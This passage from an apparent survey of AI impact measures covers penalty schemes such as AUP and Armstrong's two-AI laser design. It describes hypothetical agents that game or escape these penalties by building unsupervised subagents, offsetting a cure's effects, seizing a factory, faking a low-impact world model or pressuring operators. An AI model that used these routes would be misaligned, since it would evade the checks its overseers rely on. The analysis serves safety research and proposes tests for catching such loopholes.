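Suppose an AI can cure cancer. A cure would lower the death rate, raise the world's population and reduce hospitals' income, so a measure that counts every large change will give it a huge score. If the cure scores as high as a disaster, no weight μ will allow the cure and rule out the disaster. An AI that finds the cure anyway may try to offset its effects. In an example from Arbital, the AI kills enough people to keep the yearly number of deaths constant.

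A one-word answer can cause the same trouble. A comment under *The mathematics of reduced impact* describes an AI that only answers questions. When someone asks it whether a certain computer program halts, it answers "YES". Seeing the answer makes the person sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realises this, breaks out of its box and destroys Florida itself, so that the world matches the baseline again.

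*Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* quotes a broader doubt from Christiano. He wants powerful AI to help people enforce agreements, improve institutions and manage the effects of other AI, and he asks in what sense terrible outcomes involve more objective impact than this intended work.

Armstrong and Levinstein reply to the general difficulty by pointing out that people can't list all the harms they want to avoid, but usually have a much clearer idea of the benefit they want. Designers can therefore keep a penalty on everything except that benefit.

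### Ignoring the content of a message

The simplest exception covers the AI's output. Let O be the message that the AI sends. If the AI stays off, another device in the box sends a random message, so there is some tiny chance that O appears without the AI. The feature-based penalty from the fifth section then becomes

R = max |P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | ¬X, O)|, over all worlds w

where X is the event that switches the AI on and V_w lists the values of the chosen variables in world w. Both probabilities now take the message as given. Armstrong and Levinstein add O to the detectability measure in the same way, so that the ideal reasoner already knows the message and looks for other traces of the AI.

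Suppose O is the formula for a drug. A random device would almost never print a working formula, but if it did, people would test the drug and use it just the same. The table shows which effects still count.

| Effect | Original penalty | Penalty given the message |
|---|---|---|
| People make the drug, and cancer deaths fall | Counts | Doesn't count |
| The AI copies itself onto other computers | Counts | Counts |
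| People follow the formula and make something deadly | Counts | Doesn't count |

This also saves Florida, because a random "YES" would have caused the same sneeze. But the last row shows that the method doesn't protect against the message itself, which may be false, manipulative or deadly. Everything people do because of the message is exempt. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge this, and intend the method only to block the AI's other routes to influence. People can then concentrate on checking the message, though this may not help if they can't understand it.

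### Conditioning on a later success

Armstrong and Levinstein bring the message back under the penalty by putting a substitute in the box to supply sensible messages when the AI is off. The substitute could be a chatbot, a weaker AI, a selection of messages from the internet, or a person. A sensible message then no longer reveals that the AI was on. But the AI now has the least impact if it imitates the substitute perfectly, which would make it no more useful than the substitute.

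They get round this by conditioning on a later announcement instead of the message. Suppose the owners want stock market advice, and will announce "the AI's advice was good" if their fortune has grown tenfold after a year. If A is this announcement, the penalty is

R = max |P(V_w | X, A) − P(V_w | ¬X, A)|, over all worlds w

The AI is now penalized for differences between the world where its own advice succeeds and the world where the substitute's advice succeeds by luck. The owners are rich in both, so their wealth adds nothing to the penalty.

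In a more exact version, the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random device picks one if the AI is off. The owners announce success if the chosen stock outperforms all the others, so P(A | ¬X) = 1/1000. An AI that always picked the winner would make success a thousand times as likely, though luck could have produced the same kind of success. Armstrong and Levinstein call this a "probability pump".

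A choice among a thousand options conveys only about ten bits of information. The owners could ask for more by making success rarer, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that P(A | ¬X) must not be too low. For example, if nobody could plausibly cure cancer this year without the AI, most worlds in which someone announces a cure contain a fraud, a mistake or something stranger, so an outcome that resembles those worlds is not guaranteed to be safe.

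They also warn against making A the AI's goal, since the AI could then fake the announcement or force the owners to make it. Using A as a condition is much safer because, without the AI, the owners announce success only when they have become rich. A world with a fake announcement and poor owners would therefore differ from the baseline.

The formula still has gaps because it covers only worlds in which the advice succeeds. For example, the AI could manipulate the stock exchange in a way that leaves no trace if the advice succeeds but crashes the economy if the advice fails. The AI would incur no penalty for the crash unless the designers added a second comparison for worlds without the announcement.

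The penalty may also fail to distinguish predicting the winner from rigging the market. Suppose the AI recommends a stock that it gives a 30 percent chance of doing best. In worlds where the AI is present and succeeds, that stock has certainly won. In worlds where the random device succeeds, that stock has won only 30 percent of the time. The probability that the stock won therefore differs by 0.7 between the two cases, whether the AI only recommended it or also made it win. The penalty can reflect the rigging only through other variables, such as signs of a break-in at the exchange.

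### Two AIs and one laser

Armstrong thought an exempt output channel felt like cheating, and his *High impact from low impact* (2015) describes a design without one. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and a laser can stop it if someone provides the correct x- and y-coordinates. A single low-impact AI won't provide both, because saving the planet is a large effect.

The designers therefore use two AIs, which the later paper calls Alice and Bob. Event X switches on Alice, which supplies the x-coordinate, and event Y switches on Bob, which supplies the y-coordinate. Alice's goal counts only worlds in which Bob is off. Using the same measure as before, we can write its penalty as

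R = max |P(V_w | X, ¬Y) − P(V_w | ¬X, ¬Y)|, over all worlds w

In these worlds the laser misses because it has no correct y-coordinate. Giving the correct x-coordinate therefore changes very little, and Alice does so because its task utility rewards it. Bob has the same goal with the roles and coordinates swapped. In reality, both AIs are almost certainly on. If each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being off, the laser receives both coordinates with a probability of about 0.999998.

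The design doesn't require Alice to hold a false belief, though some readers of the 2015 post took it for a trick that a clever AI would see through. Alice can be nearly sure that Bob is on and still give those worlds no weight in its goal. Another reader asked why the designers should mention Bob instead of just asking for the x-coordinate. Without that condition, an AI would expect its designers to get the other coordinate somewhere, and would then foresee the large effect.

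One reader extended the scheme to yes-or-no questions. The designers choose a second question of no practical importance that people can't solve and that is equally likely to have either answer. Bob answers the second question, and Alice reports only whether the two questions have the same answer. Either output alone is as uninformative as a coin toss, but together they answer the first question.

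Unlike conditioning on O, this design penalises dangerous messages. If Alice hid a harmful program in the digits of its coordinate, the program could do damage even with Bob off, so Alice would incur a penalty. Harm that requires both outputs is still exempt, however. The penalty doesn't distinguish a laser aimed at the asteroid from one aimed at a city, so that distinction depends entirely on the task utilities.

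Kosoy objected to this in a comment under Armstrong's 2017 announcement of the paper. If the designers have a mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, a safe system that only solves mathematical problems could find the coordinates. If the AI has to work out the physics itself, the "correct" coordinate might affect the world through a mechanism nobody intended. A reply under Armstrong's LessWrong copy of the announcement said the asteroid was only an example of how two uncoordinated AIs could combine low impact with a large result. That is a fair reading, but any other use of the scheme would also need a safe definition of the correct output.

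A comment on the 2015 post describes a different weakness. In the worlds that Alice counts, the asteroid hits the Earth. Alice could start a Ponzi scheme to buy computing hardware, and take money only from people who wouldn't withdraw it before the collision. The penalty would then leave out most of the damage because of the collision. In reality the laser saves the planet, and the investors lose their savings. A safer task would be one whose failure leaves the rest of the world intact, so that the measure can count such damage.

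### When one AI can see the other

The scheme depends on Alice and Bob sitting in boxes and sending out numbers. If they are robots that walk around and aim the laser themselves, each will see that the other is on while acting as if it were off. Armstrong and Levinstein expect the robots to invent complicated explanations for what they see, making their behavior unpredictable.

Armstrong explored this in *The president didn't die*. In his example, an AI behaves safely if the US president dies on 1 April, and its designers want it to behave just as safely if the president lives. They could make the AI assume the president died, whatever it observes. If the president lived, the AI would then have to believe in a conspiracy to hide the death, and the longer it looked for the conspiracy without finding it, the more powerful it would think the conspirators were. With strong enough evidence that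 the president was alive, it would start to doubt the laws of physics.

Daniel Dewey suggested letting the AI learn normally and changing only this one fact before each prediction. If the vice president would certainly have started a nuclear war, the AI would treat an intact Paris as a crater. When it saw an army barracks, it would dig for the remains under imaginary rubble.

Even an AI in a box can cause this problem by building a robot. In *High impact from low impact, continued*, Armstrong identified this as a critical flaw in his scheme. Alice could build a robot that gives the right coordinate if Bob is off and does something else if Bob is on. Alice's goal gives no weight to worlds in which Bob is on, so Alice has no reason to prefer a robot that behaves well in them.

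Armstrong proposed adding a third term to Alice's goal, besides the task and the penalty. Under this term, a hypothetical superintelligence that studied Alice's output should be unable to work out that Alice cared whether Bob was on or off. If the robot's code contains no trace of this condition, the robot probably behaves the same either way. Armstrong thought the idea had potential but still had flaws.

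### Extending a learned concept of low impact

A robot built by one AI needs a goal that still works after the robot has seen the other AI. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that each AI could learn general concepts of low impact, such as "don't take over the world", for worlds in which the other is off, and then build a robot that follows these concepts in all worlds. To stop the robot from concluding that it should aim badly to keep its impact low, the designers could condition on an announcement that the asteroid missed.

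A harder problem is that many concepts agree in every world where the other AI is off but disagree when it is on. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of a concept C, "if the other AI is off, nothing happens, and if it is on, a nuclear war starts".

| Concept that the robot follows | Other AI off | Other AI on |
|---|---|---|
| "No nuclear war" | Peace | Peace |
| C | Peace | War |

An AI that checks its concepts only against worlds with the other AI off will never distinguish these two. A less contrived rule than C can fail in the same way. In *The president didn't die*, the rule "launch a coup if the vice president takes office" prevents the nuclear war. If the president dies on 1 April, the rule "launch a coup on 2 April" has the same result. But if the president lives, the second rule leads to a coup against a peaceful government, while the first does nothing.

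Whether the definition of C contains an "if" depends on which words we start with, so the "if" is not a good reason to exclude C. Someone who already had the concept C could define war as "C if the other AI is on, and not C if it is off". The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point with the colour "grue", which in Armstrong's version means green if some fact X is true and blue if it is false. *Green Emeralds, Grue Diamonds* describes a planet with suns of different colours, where diamonds glow green under some suns and blue under another. "Grue" is an everyday word there because it matches a physical property of diamonds.

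#### A test for natural concepts

In *Grue, Bleen, and natural categories*, Armstrong therefore defined naturalness by the evidence that an AI expects to find. Let X now mean that the *other* AI is on, let Z be the concept to test, and let e be a piece of evidence. The test uses the ratio

K(e) = P(X and Z | e) · P(not X and not Z | e) / [P(X and not Z | e) · P(not X and Z | e)]

Z is natural, given X, if the logarithm of K is the same whatever evidence arrives. The variance of this logarithm measures how far Z is from being natural.

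For example, suppose that war and X are independent and each has a probability of ½. Then K is 1 for both "war" and C. If a news report raises the probability of war to 0.9 without revealing anything about X, K stays at 1 for "war" but rises to (0.45 · 0.45)/(0.05 · 0.05) = 81 for C, so the test correctly rejects C. K rises for C because the report supports C if the other AI is on and counts against it otherwise.

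With real evidence, even a natural concept can have some variance, for example if somebody writes a sentence linking an object's colour to the time of day and the AI gives it any credence. Armstrong found no principled limit on how much variance to allow. A concept could also pass if it nearly always agreed with a natural concept but agreed with an unnatural one in rare cases. He tried to exclude such mixtures by requiring that no concept can be split into more natural parts, but wasn't certain that his definition did this.

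#### Applying the test to the laser

*Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact* adds a limit on how much a concept's probability may change. The robot's values can use only variables for which

1/100 ≤ P(Z = a | X) / P(Z = a | ¬X) ≤ 100

for every possible value a. The sight of another robot would be almost impossible if the other AI were off, so it breaks the limit, and the robot's values can't refer to it. The asteroid's collision with the Earth stays within the limit if the laser is imperfect and reduces the chance of a collision by a factor of about ten.

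A reader suggested that the robot could get around these rules by building a program with fixed code that starts a nuclear war only if the other AI is on. "The robot built this program" seems to be a natural category, since it is true or false regardless of X. Armstrong replied that the category fails because a later war would be evidence for it only if X is true. The reader pointed out that "a laser destroyed the asteroid" fails for the same reason, since the asteroid's destruction shows that the y-coordinate was right only if the other AI supplied x. Armstrong agreed and said that the AI would use "the asteroid hits the Earth" instead.

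The reader then objected that a hundredfold increase is far too much for an event like nuclear war. If the chance of war were 0.1 percent, the AI could raise it to 10 percent without breaking the limit. Armstrong suggested reducing the factor to about 2 and conditioning both probabilities on an announcement that the asteroid missed, so that the rescue itself doesn't break the stricter limit.

He expected the AI to do nothing, or very little, if it couldn't build a suitable robot or found a way to avoid having a large effect. If an unnatural concept passed the tests, the robot's behaviour would be undefined and possibly dangerous. He ended the post unsure whether the idea was sound.

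Later work has taken up the problem of extending concepts more than the schemes. AXRP's *18 - Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, is about extending an AI's concepts sensibly to new situations, as when the concept of mass has to be extended after learning special relativity. The 2023 review by Naiff and Goel discusses Armstrong and Levinstein's measures but not the message, announcement or laser schemes. It says that using a penalty as a satisfactory constraint is an open problem.

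### Exempting the consequences of the task

A more direct approach is to reward the task and exempt the effects it requires from the penalty, though someone has to decide which effects those are. A 2021 AXRP interview with Victoria Krakovna describes the aim as minimising large effects that are "not absolutely necessary" for the objective.

Arbital gives the example of an AI that has to paint all cars pink. Its owners want people to notice the new colour, so the impact penalty should exempt that effect. But if it exempts every consequence of a car being pink, the AI can use pink nanomachines that keep copying themselves after they have covered the car. Exempting only the strictly necessary consequences is too narrow, because the AI could paint the cars and then obscure people's vision. People noticing the colour is therefore avoidable and would still be penalised, which gives the AI a reason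 to prevent it.

The designers could instead exempt consequences that follow from *most* ways of doing the task. This would exempt people noticing the pink paint, but not the paint replicating, since few paints do. Arbital objects that typical consequences can be bad too. For example, an AI that shuts down a nuclear power plant should try to release less radioactivity than is typical.

Conditioning on an announcement has the same fault. Suppose 30 percent of successful shutdowns without the AI release radioactivity. An AI that releases it equally often has a gap of zero on this variable, while an AI that prevents every release has a gap of 0.3. Counting only increases in radioactivity would remove the penalty for preventing releases, but the designer would have to know that radioactivity is bad.

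Arbital concludes that the line between permitted and forbidden large effects may depend on human values, a dependence that impact measures were meant to avoid. Naiff and Goel argue that people agree more about impact than about value. For example, Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland a large event. But agreement about which effects are large doesn't settle which of them designers should permit.

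People could make this decision one task at a time. For a cancer cure, Arbital suggests a short list of permitted effects, such as people feeling healthier and a larger population using more resources, with a penalty on everything else. The AI could also list all of a plan's large effects in order of size and ask its operators for guidance, as in the fifth section. Reviewing that list is much easier than listing every possible harm in advance, but it requires a measure that leaves no large effect off the list. Asking for guidance also gives the AI a reason to influence the operators, because each approval, even a mistaken one, lowers its penalty.

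## Checking for ways to keep the score low while gaining influence

An agent with an impact penalty benefits from any plan with a low impact score, even if the plan changes a great deal. Designers have to find such plans before the agent does. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that if designers rule out these plans one at a time, they will stop when they can't think of any more reasons why the idea is unsafe, which doesn't mean that it is safe.

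The best-known loophole affects measures of ability, such as AUP and relative reachability, which depend on how well *the agent* could do various things. Naiff and Goel call such measures *indexical* because they refer to one particular agent. If that agent builds a *subagent*, a second system that acts on its own, the subagent's abilities affect the score only if they change what the first agent can do.

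In the garage key example from the fifth section, AUP penalises the robot for taking the key because the robot could then open the garage. Suppose the robot instead builds a helper that takes the key, keeps the garage shut and ignores all orders. The robot is no closer to opening the garage than if it had done nothing, so it incurs no penalty for that utility, even though a machine it built now holds the key.

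### A helper in a small grid world

Armstrong worked through the problem on a grid like the one in the third section in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020). The task is to get any robot onto a blue button, and the only auxiliary utility rewards getting any robot onto a red one. Reaching either button after t turns is worth γᵗ. The robot starts eight turns from the red button, so its attainable utility for that button is γ⁸, or 0.43 if γ = 0.9. Nothing in this world moves by itself, so the inaction baseline stays at 0.43.

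Suppose first that the penalty counts only *gains* in this ability. The short corridor to the blue button passes close to the red one, so a robot with a heavy penalty takes a winding corridor instead, which takes 28 turns and makes the task worth only 0.05. But the robot can assemble parts next to it into a subagent that needs just nine turns by the short corridor. If assembly takes five turns, the task is worth 0.23. The robot does better by building the subagent as long as assembly takes fewer than 19 turns.

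On its way, the subagent stands next to the red button and could press it on the next turn, so its own attainable utility is 0.9. The robot is at its starting point, eight turns away, so the robot's attainable utility is still 0.43 and its penalty is zero.

This works only if the robot gives up control of the subagent. If the robot could shout "go south!" and the subagent would obey, the robot could get the red button pressed in one turn, and its attainable utility would rise to 0.9. The robot must also keep its attainable utility from rising while it builds the subagent, so it fixes the subagent's program early, makes it hard to change, and attaches the legs last. Under this program, the subagent does nothing while the robot pursues the red button and otherwise works on the task.

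The subagent is still partly restricted. If the short corridor ran *over* the red button, the robot could get the button pressed just by waiting, so its attainable utility would rise towards 1 as the subagent approached. The restriction has changed from "don't become able to change this" to "don't change this". Armstrong shows the difference with an auxiliary utility that counts only if a robot stays on the red button for an odd number of turns. The subagent can walk onto the button, wait one extra turn and leave. The robot can't do the same without a penalty, because its attainable utility is calculated as if it would stay for an odd number of turns.

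An earlier post by Armstrong, *Appendix*, gives an example with clearer stakes. A corridor contains devices that permanently enable a robot to teleport anywhere, which represents becoming very powerful. A robot with a heavy penalty for any change in its ability zigzags down the corridor, staying exactly two moves from the nearest device. If it can build a subagent, the subagent goes straight to a device. The subagent can then promise to teleport the robot to the red button in two turns if the robot ever asks, and can take the robot apart. The robot never asks, but the promise keeps its attainable utility unchanged. Turner replied that solving this was the main remaining challenge in impact measurement.

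#### Why a penalty on losses survives

Now suppose the penalty counts only *losses* of ability, and the red button starts 15 turns away, which gives an attainable utility of 0.21. If the robot can build a complete subagent from spare parts, it can stay at home and keep all its abilities while the subagent does the task, so it incurs no penalty.

Armstrong tests the penalty properly by giving the subagent no legs. The robot can hand over its own legs, but then it can no longer reach the red button. Its attainable utility falls to zero if the subagent ignores the button, and also once the subagent has pressed it, because the button works only once. The robot can avoid the penalty only by building a subagent that obeys it, since being able to give an order counts as an ability. Together, the robot and the subagent then keep the ability that the measure was meant to protect.

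If the penalty applies to any change, the robot needs a subagent that obeys it only to a limited degree. Suppose that the red button is again eight turns away in the baseline and only the subagent has legs. The subagent must go to the button if the robot tells it to, and take exactly eight turns to get there. Armstrong compares this to keeping your cash low by spending it while carrying a bank card. He concedes that many auxiliary utilities would impose many such constraints at once, but a capable subagent could plan around them, and it only has to reduce the penalty.

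With a stepwise baseline, the penalty is zero on every turn in which the robot does nothing. The robot can therefore build a subagent and then stand still, and only the building can be penalized, whatever the subagent does later. The inaction rollouts introduced for delayed effects mostly fix this. They predict what happens if the robot stays idle, as it plans to, so the penalty for building the subagent includes the subagent's later effects on the measure. Armstrong notes that this requires the same idle policy in the baseline and the rollouts. If the policies differ, the subagent can behave well in the rollouts but act freely in reality.

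| What the penalty counts | Does a subagent defeat it with a stepwise baseline and no rollouts? | Does a subagent defeat it with an inaction baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in features of the world | Yes | No |
| Losses of the agent's ability | Yes | No |
| Gains in the agent's ability | Yes | Mostly |

A designer could test whether an agent builds a helper to avoid the penalty by leaving building materials in a test world and checking whether the task still gets done after the agent stops acting. The designer could also recalculate the penalty as if the helper were the agent, but this requires knowing that there is a helper.

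### How far the repairs get

We could try adding the subagent's abilities to the agent's own, but then we have to define a subagent. Armstrong points out that a boulder rolling down the corridor could serve the same purpose as a subagent. It makes no sense to ask how well the boulder could reach the red button if it wanted to, yet a subagent with a fixed program has no more choice than the boulder does. The agent may not even need a subagent, because it can restrict its own future actions, as the robot in the third section did when it blocked its way south. Armstrong considers subagents a special case of this. Naiff and Goel add that the agent could persuade a person to do the work.

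A reader of *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* considered removing the comparison with doing nothing, so that the agent would be penalised for any high attainable utility, but saw that this would give the agent a reason to stop people from becoming good at the auxiliary goal. The reader blamed the loophole on the formula's failure to distinguish people from subagents. When a child breaks a vase, we consider the child's age and many other factors to decide whether the parents are responsible, and the formula includes no such factors.

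Turner's main repair replaces the auxiliary utilities with the agent's own goal. He argues that an agent usually seeks power in order to pursue its goal better, so a designer should penalise exactly that. If V* and Q* now refer to the task reward, the penalty for action a in state s is

μ · max(E[V*(s′)] − E[V*(s″)], 0) / (V*(s) − Q*(s, ∅))

where s′ is the next state after a and s″ is the next state after doing nothing. The numerator is the agent's gain in ability at its own task, not counting the immediate reward. The denominator is what a turn of inaction would lose. A stand-in for power, such as the agent's ability to survive, might stay level while its real power grew. This can't happen here, because the measured ability is the one the agent wants.

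The repaired penalty protects against less. It doesn't discourage a cleaning robot from smashing a vase, because doing so doesn't make the robot better at cleaning. Critics also feared that, depending on the penalty's weight, the agent would either do nothing or simply maximise its reward.

Armstrong found that a subagent could defeat this version as well. Suppose the subagent is one turn from completion and needs five turns to do the task. The agent programs it to keep them both idle for one turn if it is completed on time, and to start immediately if it is completed a turn late. The agent can then compare two choices:

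- If it completes the subagent now, it spends one turn on building, one on idling and five on the task.
- If it does nothing now, it spends one turn on idling, one on building and five on the task.

Both take seven turns, so the numerator is zero and the agent completes the subagent without penalty. Turner had fixed several earlier faults in AUP and expected to fix more, but he accepted that none of his changes had fixed this one. He later thought it somewhat more likely than not that there was no clean solution.

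More recently, Nayebi extended the multi-step theorem from the sixth section to agents that can create further agents, even if they learn each of their five utilities only approximately. But the theorem limits the discount factor, so it doesn't cover an agent that spends many turns building a helper for a distant payoff.

Heitzig and Potham instead measure *people's* abilities. If a subagent locks the owner out, the owner loses the same options as if the robot had done it. This approach detects subagents that reduce people's options, but not those that gain power without yet doing so.

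### Using power to keep options open

Relative reachability passes Armstrong's test because it penalises only losses of reachability. But Naiff and Goel point out that a powerful agent can cause large changes and still keep its options, since it has many more actions available.

In the house with ten objects, the state is just the number of intact objects. The robot can break any number of them in one step but can't repair them. If γ = 0.9 and the robot breaks everything, the relative reachability penalty is about 0.83, because the robot can no longer reach any of the other ten states. If it first takes over a factory that can replace any number of objects in one step, it can still restore the full house after breaking everything, with a reachability of 0.9 instead of 1. That is its only loss, so the penalty is about 0.009. Taking over the factory adds no penalty, because a losses-only measure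 doesn't count gains.

The owner may never get the objects back, since the measure only requires that the robot *could* replace them. A designer can detect this loophole by giving the agent better tools and scoring the same destructive plan again. If the score drops sharply, the measure gives the agent a reason to collect tools. Penalising gains in ability would discourage the factory takeover, but a subagent can mostly escape that kind of penalty. So it is hard to close both loopholes at once with measures of the agent's own ability.

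### Measures that do not refer to the agent

The long list of features from Armstrong and Levinstein is not indexical, so if a subagent floods a city, the features change just as much as if the robot had done it. With the inaction baseline, the robot therefore can't keep its score low by using a subagent, as long as the list includes something the flood affects. Naiff and Goel also think that extra power weakens this measure less than it weakens reachability, though a powerful agent can still do more damage within its limits.

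Impact measures based on a list of features don't give the early warning that a penalty on power would. A robot that quietly gets hold of a detonator may not change any of the listed features until it uses the detonator. AUP could penalise the robot just for having the new options. A feature-based measure can stop a takeover only if enough of the features change while the takeover is under way.

Designers who measure impact with features also have to describe the world and decide how much each difference counts. Turner sees avoiding this as a major advantage of AUP. An auxiliary utility can depend directly on the agent's observations, so the agent needs only an ordinary model for predicting them, with no separate way to turn them into states of the world and compare those states. Measures based on features also can't easily resist subagents without the inaction baseline, so designers who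 use them have to accept the incentive this baseline gives the agent to offset the effects of its actions.

Another of Armstrong's ideas avoids defining a subagent by measuring how much the AI would matter to an unrestrained agent that expands through space, turning everything it can into whatever it values. An AI with much influence, whether direct or through subagents, would sooner or later get in this expander's way or be worth planning for. If learning that the AI exists makes almost no difference to the expander's prospects, the AI probably has little influence. Nobody has to build the expander, because the AI only has to estimate what such an agent would expect. Armstrong suggested repeating the test for many expander goals, and also comparing the AI's importance with that of a single human. He considered the idea underdeveloped. The goals must not refer to the AI directly, and a gap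 in the set of goals could still hide a large effect.

### Effects that nobody can predict

A useful measure has to ignore most chaotic effects, as the first section explained. The feature measure, Armstrong and Levinstein's expected gaps for many utilities, and AUP all do this by comparing probabilities or averages, which leave out whatever the agent can't predict.

The exemption can give an unpredictable method of causing harm a lower score than a predictable one, which was the concern about poison described on Arbital. Suppose a robot has to dispose of a drum of poison in a town with 1,000 gardens, and the feature list records whether each garden is healthy. If the robot empties the drum into a particular garden, the probability that this garden dies rises from 0 to 1. If it pours the poison down an old pipe that leads to one of the gardens, and it doesn't know which, each garden's probability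 of dying rises by only 0.001. One garden dies in both cases, but the largest gap in probability is a thousand times smaller when the robot uses the pipe.

The robot also has a reason to avoid looking at a map of the pipes, because the largest gap would rise to 1 whichever garden the map shows. Armstrong and Levinstein welcome the effect of an AI's limited ability to predict, because it helps separate accidents from deliberate changes. But an AI that can choose what to find out can deliberately keep a harmful effect looking like an accident.

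As with the death toll in the first section, adding the *number* of dead gardens to the list solves this case, with or without the map. More generally, a designer can look for the problem by scoring a plan at several levels of detail and having a better-informed model score it again. A jump in the score suggests that it had been low because of missing information.

Measuring totals doesn't help if the agent makes its influence depend on something it will learn later. Suppose an election is a toss-up, and a robot sets up a device that will make Alice win if tomorrow's closing share price is an even number and Bob win if it is odd. If both are equally likely, each candidate's chance today is still ½, so the measured impact on the result is zero. But the device now decides the election, and the robot will know the winner before anybody else, once the market closes. Including the share price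 among the background facts reveals the device's effect, because Alice's chance given an even price has risen from ½ to 1. The designer would have to include the right fact without including the ones that make harmless actions look decisive.

Exempting unpredictable effects from the impact score poses a limited danger, because an agent can't use an effect it will never be able to predict as a means to its goal. For example, a truly random change of president doesn't help it make paperclips. The exemption mainly allows the agent to cause harm when it can't foresee who will suffer, or to delay the point at which it can predict the result.

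Krakovna raised the general worry that an agent might deliberately cause butterfly effects if they carried no penalty. The easiest solution she could see was to restrict the agent's ability to model the effects of its actions, which would also make it less useful. She thought measures of options would handle chaos better in one respect. If an auxiliary utility rewards intact vases, breaking a vase makes that utility harder to satisfy in every possible future, however much those futures differ in other ways. This advantage depends on choosing auxiliary utilities that aren't mostly about irrelevant detail.

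### Impact according to the agent's own model

Every measure so far needs predictions, usually from the agent itself. Naiff and Goel stress that the agent's model of the world determines both the baseline and the distance from it, and that this model will change as the agent learns. An update may leave the formula intact but change what it measures. They compare this to a person who loses their faith and stops considering private blasphemy a serious act. An AI could similarly replace the concepts that its penalty uses, so that "low impact" no longer matches what people mean by it.

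A change of model can damage any deviation measure. A list of features needs a way to identify each feature under the new model, and an auxiliary utility may refer to something the new model doesn't contain. A designer could keep a fixed set of plans, with human judgments of how drastic each is, and score them again after every update. If a plan to empty the house now scores close to zero, the update has damaged the measure. But fixed test plans can't cover a concept that fails only in new situations.

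The agent might also distort the model on purpose. If it made itself believe that the council returns all discarded furniture within a day, throwing everything out would seem to have almost no lasting impact. This problem goes beyond an AI rewriting the penalty, which the third section covered, because it can occur even if the formula stays as the designer wrote it.

Naiff and Goel think an agent has an even stronger incentive to fake a low impact than to tamper with its reward, which is a well-known problem. An agent that fakes its reward may stop doing the real task, while one that fakes its impact can pursue the task by drastic methods. A false model could also make the agent worse at the task, so it would do best to corrupt only the predictions used to calculate the penalty. Using one model for both the task and the penalty would make this harder, though the agent could still choose errors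 that affect only the penalty.

In 2023 they found little work connecting either problem to low impact. They suggest testing impact measures in small worlds where the agent observes only part of what happens and has an imperfect model. Another suggestion is to let the agent learn its world model, leave that model unchanged, and then train a separate classifier on people's ratings of impact. This avoids damage from later updates, but only as long as the agent stops revising its model. The agent could also still learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

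A reader of Turner's work suggested that an agent could also lower its score by believing it was in a simulation. The agent might plan to take over the world and fill it with simulations of itself, in which a takeover has no effect. If it carried out the plan, nearly every agent with its memories would be simulated. It could therefore conclude that it was probably simulated already and that its plan had almost no impact. Turner replied that AUP's reward gives the agent no particular reason to think this way, because it chooses actions by a fixed formula, not by what it would believe about where it is. The reader still thought the problem might return for an agent that learns its reward function and has to guess which of many similar agents it is.

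### Many agents with little impact each

A group of agents can cause a large change even if each one has a low impact. Suppose 1,000 robots each take a bucket of water from a pond, and the fish die if the robots take more than 900 buckets. The fish die whether or not any particular robot takes its bucket, because the other 999 still take theirs. So each robot's impact on the fish is zero, as each coin's influence was in the odd-heads game.

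Several agents can each score low while having a large combined influence. This problem affects any measure that compares one agent's actions with its own inaction, including measures on world states, because the other agents act in both worlds. Convex penalties make it worse because splitting up the work lowers the total penalty. Testing one agent at a time will never reveal the problem. A designer has to simulate the whole group in one world and compare it with a world that has none of them.

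Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making the AIs indifferent to one another as a patch. This stops an AI from planning around what the others will do, but it doesn't save the fish, because a robot that ignores the other 999 expects to take one harmless bucket, so its measured impact is still zero. Alice and Bob deflect an asteroid in the same way in the previous section.

We could instead compare the actual world with one in which none of the robots runs. Every robot is then penalized for the dead fish, but the fish die whether or not any one robot takes water, so the penalty doesn't affect any robot's choice. The penalty would work if all the robots ran the same program and each treated its choice as a choice for the whole group.

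The Shapley value from the second section offers another way to divide the responsibility. Suppose the weighted penalty for the dead fish is 5,000, and a bucket is worth 1 to the robot that takes it. If all 1,000 robots take water, each has an equal share of 5. A robot that takes none has a share of 0, so each robot does better by not taking water. Robots keep dropping out until 900 are left, and the fish survive. But this method requires a complete record of who takes water, and a robot could still avoid its share by sending a helper that isn't in the record.

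## Testing a measure in simulated worlds and on working agents

Researchers can find many faults in an impact measure by working through small examples on paper, and they also look for faults by training agents in simulated worlds. The agent learns from a visible reward, which covers only its task. The researchers then judge its behaviour by a second score, hidden from the agent, that also counts side effects. If the agent collects nearly all the reward but gets a poor hidden score, the reward leaves out something the designers care about, and any impact penalty they added hasn't made up for it.

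### A visible reward and a hidden score

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of such worlds covering eight safety problems. Each world is a grid of at most ten by ten squares. In most of them the agent moves one square at a time, loses 1 point per step and earns 50 for reaching the goal, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The side-effects world is the source of the box example in the fifth section. Its hidden score equals the visible reward, minus 5 if the box ends up stuck against a wall or minus 10 if it ends up in a corner.

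Suppose the route that pushes the box into the corner takes five steps, and the careful route takes seven.

| Behaviour | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Push the box into the corner | 45 | 35 |
| Push the box aside and keep it movable | 43 | 43 |
| Stand still for 100 steps | −100 | −100 |

An agent whose penalty is too heavy stands still and scores far below the agent that ruins the box. Leike and colleagues accept this because they want the hidden score to cover everything the designer wants, including completing the task.

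Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to collect a high reward and ignored whether the box could still move. This was expected because neither had an impact penalty, but it gave later methods a baseline. Getting the agents to pursue even the visible reward well took a lot of tuning, so an agent could fail such a test because it has a bad goal or because it learned badly.

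The hidden score can also be badly chosen. In the house example, a natural choice is u + v, cleanliness plus the value of the contents. Wait then scores 10, Careful 17 and Fast 10. Gamble scores 30 or 10 depending on the coin, so it averages 20 over many episodes and looks like the best plan, even though it empties the house half of the time. A researcher who reports only this average repeats the mistake of the expected-difference measure. Counting the episodes in which the owner loses the furniture would reveal the problem.

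### Separating the baseline from the deviation measure

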